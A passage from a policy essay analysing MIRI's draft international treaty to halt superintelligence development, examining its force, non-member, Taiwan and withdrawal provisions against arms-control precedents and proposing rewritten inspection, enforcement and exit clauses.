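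The definitions make this more dangerous. Under Article II, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs about a million dollars. A company that miscounted its operations could give a rival government a legal argument for attacking its data centre, although the proportionality requirement should rule that out.

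Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants and the December 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither is encouraging. The Iranian case was discussed earlier. In Iraq, the inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, which the paper does not mention, is a closer legal match. It allowed Britain, Greece or Turkey to act alone if joint action proved impossible, but solely to restore the settlement the treaty protected. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in July 1974, five days after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there. The draft's Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but the attacking state would again be the first judge of its own case, and this time the target might have nuclear weapons.

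Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty says, and that stating the consequences openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits. This is a fair defence of rules on force, but a weaker defence of a promise not to retaliate, because no government under attack could be relied on to keep it.

### States that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition's restrictions therefore have to reach everyone. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that this is possible even if some countries don't join, because outsiders would lack chips and members' obligations would follow people abroad. No member could fund, teach or host banned research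 anywhere, and researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for others to hire.

The reply offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with such states. Both suffered heavily from sanctions, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest precedent for the draft, and it did well by ordinary standards. Since 1970, only India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left, have acquired and kept nuclear weapons. Under the draft, however, a single breakout would be a catastrophe, so a record of four would be a failure.

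Taiwan, the main chipmaker, poses a separate problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the model of Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which rest on an arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan has accepted these inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this part of the draft has a good precedent.

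The exit clause has almost no precedent. The 12 months' notice comes from the Outer Space Treaty, but Article XV also makes a departing state hand over or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment under the other parties' supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to dismantle its data centres after deciding that the agreement threatened its supreme interests.

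### What the drafters concede and what critics object to

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think an uncontrolled race would carry a greater risk of tyranny than the agreement would. They call their numbers guesses and accept that the political will does not exist. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing.

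The text has already moved towards what major powers might accept. The previous version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more centralised, while the November version leaves much of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence services. The earlier annotations advise against smaller first steps, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand. The November version includes a staged path, from joint declarations and notices of large training runs to tested verification and then limits, which resembles the sequence arms controllers have usually followed.

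Some of the strongest objections come from people who also fear superintelligence but would rather let AI advance slowly under control, because more capable models could help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They doubt that any halt could last for decades through changes of government, and they fear that the research ban would stop the safety work that might end it. Scher and colleagues answer that relying on AI to solve alignment is an irresponsible gamble, and that a treaty built for a long halt can always end early. The draft does let the Technical Body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, but whether that would be enough depends on how often two rival governments vetoed them.

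Others find the 16-chip limit needlessly strict, since such a cluster would need about a thousand years to match the largest training runs of 2025. MIRI replies that the limit protects the treaty's own training cap, which the same cluster could reach in two years. A more basic question is why a superpower would sign at all. MIRI assumes that at least some leaders are already frightened and would then be choosing between supervised chips inside the coalition and no chips outside it. But the threat of having no chips is weakening for a country that makes its own, as China increasingly does.

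### Three clauses rewritten

The clauses on inspection, force and withdrawal seem the weakest for parties that accept no court. Articles X and XI could read:

> The United States or China may order an inspection of any site in the other's territory, up to 20 times a year. The host opens the site within 24 hours unless both governments cancel the inspection. The inspectors are experts from third countries whom both governments approved at signing. Their report of the facts stands after ten days unless both governments reject it.

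This applies the default rule proposed earlier, and it removes the accused's veto without creating a judge. But a rival could send experts into 20 military sites a year, and Congress would have to accept the clause without the kind of national-security exception it wrote into the law on chemical inspections. If both sides kept such an exception, the clause would cover commercial data centres but miss the military projects each side fears most.

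Article XII could read:

> No party attacks, hacks or sabotages a declared site. When inspectors report a forbidden training run, the host stops it within a day. Until it does, the other parties cut off its rented computing and chip deliveries, and it loses part of its deposit each month. This agreement does not change the rights of states under the UN Charter.

This version keeps the penalties and the protection for declared sites proposed earlier. It would not physically stop a government determined to finish a training run. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in twelve days, before the penalties hurt much. Anyone who accepts the draft's premise may find that intolerable, and would probably plan for military action regardless of the treaty's terms. The change does mean that a false alarm would no longer bring permission to attack.

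Article XV could read:

> A party may leave after 12 months' notice. It observes the limits and admits inspectors until the last day, and any open case against it continues. It keeps its own chips but loses access to computing in other members' territory.

A major power might obey this version. If a state left, the others would have about 15 months before it could finish a 90-day training run, whereas a state that had complied with MIRI's version would first have to rebuild its supply of chips. Scher and colleagues mention that some of that time could be recovered by building new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They think secure controls are probably two to five years away, and each power would have to let the other hold an off-switch for its data centres.
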